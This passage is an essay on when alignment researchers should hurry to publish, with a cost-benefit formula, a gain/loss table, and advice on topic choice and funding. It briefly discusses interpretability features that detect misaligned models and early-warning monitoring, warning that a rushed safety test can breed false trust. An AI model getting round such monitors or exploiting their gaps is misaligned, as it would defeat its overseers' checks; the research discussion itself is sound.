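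Some alignment researchers have a good reason to hurry that is unrelated to credit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that if AI systems could fully build their own successors, the methods for securing, monitoring and shaping them would become much more important. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned of new dangers from faster progress and called on companies to slow down voluntarily. A method for detecting misbehaviour is most useful if it is ready before the systems that need it, so even a carefully checked result may be of little use if it arrives two years late.

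Suppose a result is worth a total of 100 units a year to its users. If a team hurries and publishes three months before its rival, users gain 25 units from having the result earlier. But if haste makes the result 10 percent less useful and nobody repairs the flaw for three years, users lose 10 units a year, or 30 in total, so hurrying does slightly more harm than good.

In general, hurrying is worthwhile if

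t > qL

where t is the time gained, q is the fraction of the value lost and L is the time until someone repairs the flaw. Three years is about how long it took for a better version of a protein structure to appear, where one did. Alignment researchers may be faster, and the answer changes considerably if they are.

| Situation, with three months gained | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less useful, repaired after three years | 25 | 30 |
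| 10% less useful, repaired after 13 months | 25 | 11 |
| 10% less useful, repaired by the rival's paper after three months | 25 | 2.5 |
| 50% less useful, repaired after one year | 25 | 50 |
| 10% less useful, never repaired, but needed only for two years | 25 | 20 |

The paper that added comparisons with random directions appeared roughly thirteen months after Wang's. If corrections take that long, publishing early is clearly right when the flaw is small. It is even better if the rival finishes its own careful version, because the flaw then lasts only until the second paper appears. This is close to what happened with dead features in 2023. A rival that gives up when it is scooped, or rushes in the same way, does not correct the flaw.

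The final row gives the strongest argument for speed. If powerful AI systems will arrive within two years and make today's methods obsolete, a small flaw in a result will do little harm because the result won't be used for long. This argument works only if publishing sooner gets the result into use sooner. A developer that would adopt a new method on the same date either way gains nothing from a paper that appears three months earlier.

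The sum also leaves out the harm a flawed result can do, counting it as merely less useful. A safety test can be worse than no test if people wrongly trust it. In Wang's experiments, the toxic persona feature perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models, and Wang and colleagues proposed using such features in an early-warning system. They cautioned that their case was relatively easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for. If a hurried team left out that warning and a company released a dangerous model because the feature did not activate, the harm could be far greater than anything in the table. Results that people will use to declare a model safe therefore need the extra months, while results that help people understand a model can reasonably appear early, with their gaps marked.

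### Choosing a topic, and choosing whom to fund

For someone choosing a research topic, what matters is how much sooner the world gets a result because they worked on it. Suppose a result on a crowded topic is worth 100 units a year, but a rival would reach it three months later. Getting there first adds 25 units. A result on a neglected topic that is worth only 20 units a year, but that nobody else would reach for three years, adds 60, and the researcher could work on it without hurrying. But topics are often neglected because they are difficult or because experienced people think they lead nowhere, so the chance of success may be much lower.

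Researchers still have good reasons to join a crowded topic. Existing tools, code and experienced colleagues make a newcomer productive sooner. OpenAI's team said that sparse autoencoders had let them make progress faster than simpler methods would have, which was possible only because others had spent years on this popular technique. An important result also needs confirmation from people who did not produce it, ideally using different models or data. A researcher who can get access to something other teams lack can contribute more than one who would run the same experiment on the same model.

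Researchers in a crowded topic may be safest doing the work that those racing to publish first leave out. A researcher who planned from the start to test the persona explanation with random controls or in other models would have lost little when Wang's paper appeared, because it would have supplied the explanation to test. Such a researcher expects to be second, but has to find an employer or funder who values this kind of work.

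Suppose a funder is choosing between adding a team to a popular question and starting one on a question half as valuable that nobody is working on. If each team has an independent 30 percent chance of answering its question, the first team on the popular question adds 30 percentage points to the chance of success, the second adds 21 and the third about 15. A first team on the less valuable question adds the equivalent of 15 points, so it is worth about as much as a third team on the popular one. This calculation leaves out the value of confirming results, which favours adding a team to the popular question, and the effect of competition on how carefully teams work, which counts against it. It also assumes that the teams' chances are independent. Five teams that try the same method on the same model will tend to fail together, and a funder would do better to pay one of them to try something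 else.

Funders can also reduce the pressure on the teams they already support. They could promise to continue a grant if a rival publishes first, provided the team uses the remaining time to confirm or extend the result. They could judge applicants partly on controls and replications, and pay for the computing time these require, so that a small team would have less reason to publish before doing them. Paying for short public reports of failed approaches would also help. Anthropic's account of its unsuccessful attempt to build more readable neurons took up only a few paragraphs of a long paper, but publishing it earlier could have saved another team months of work.
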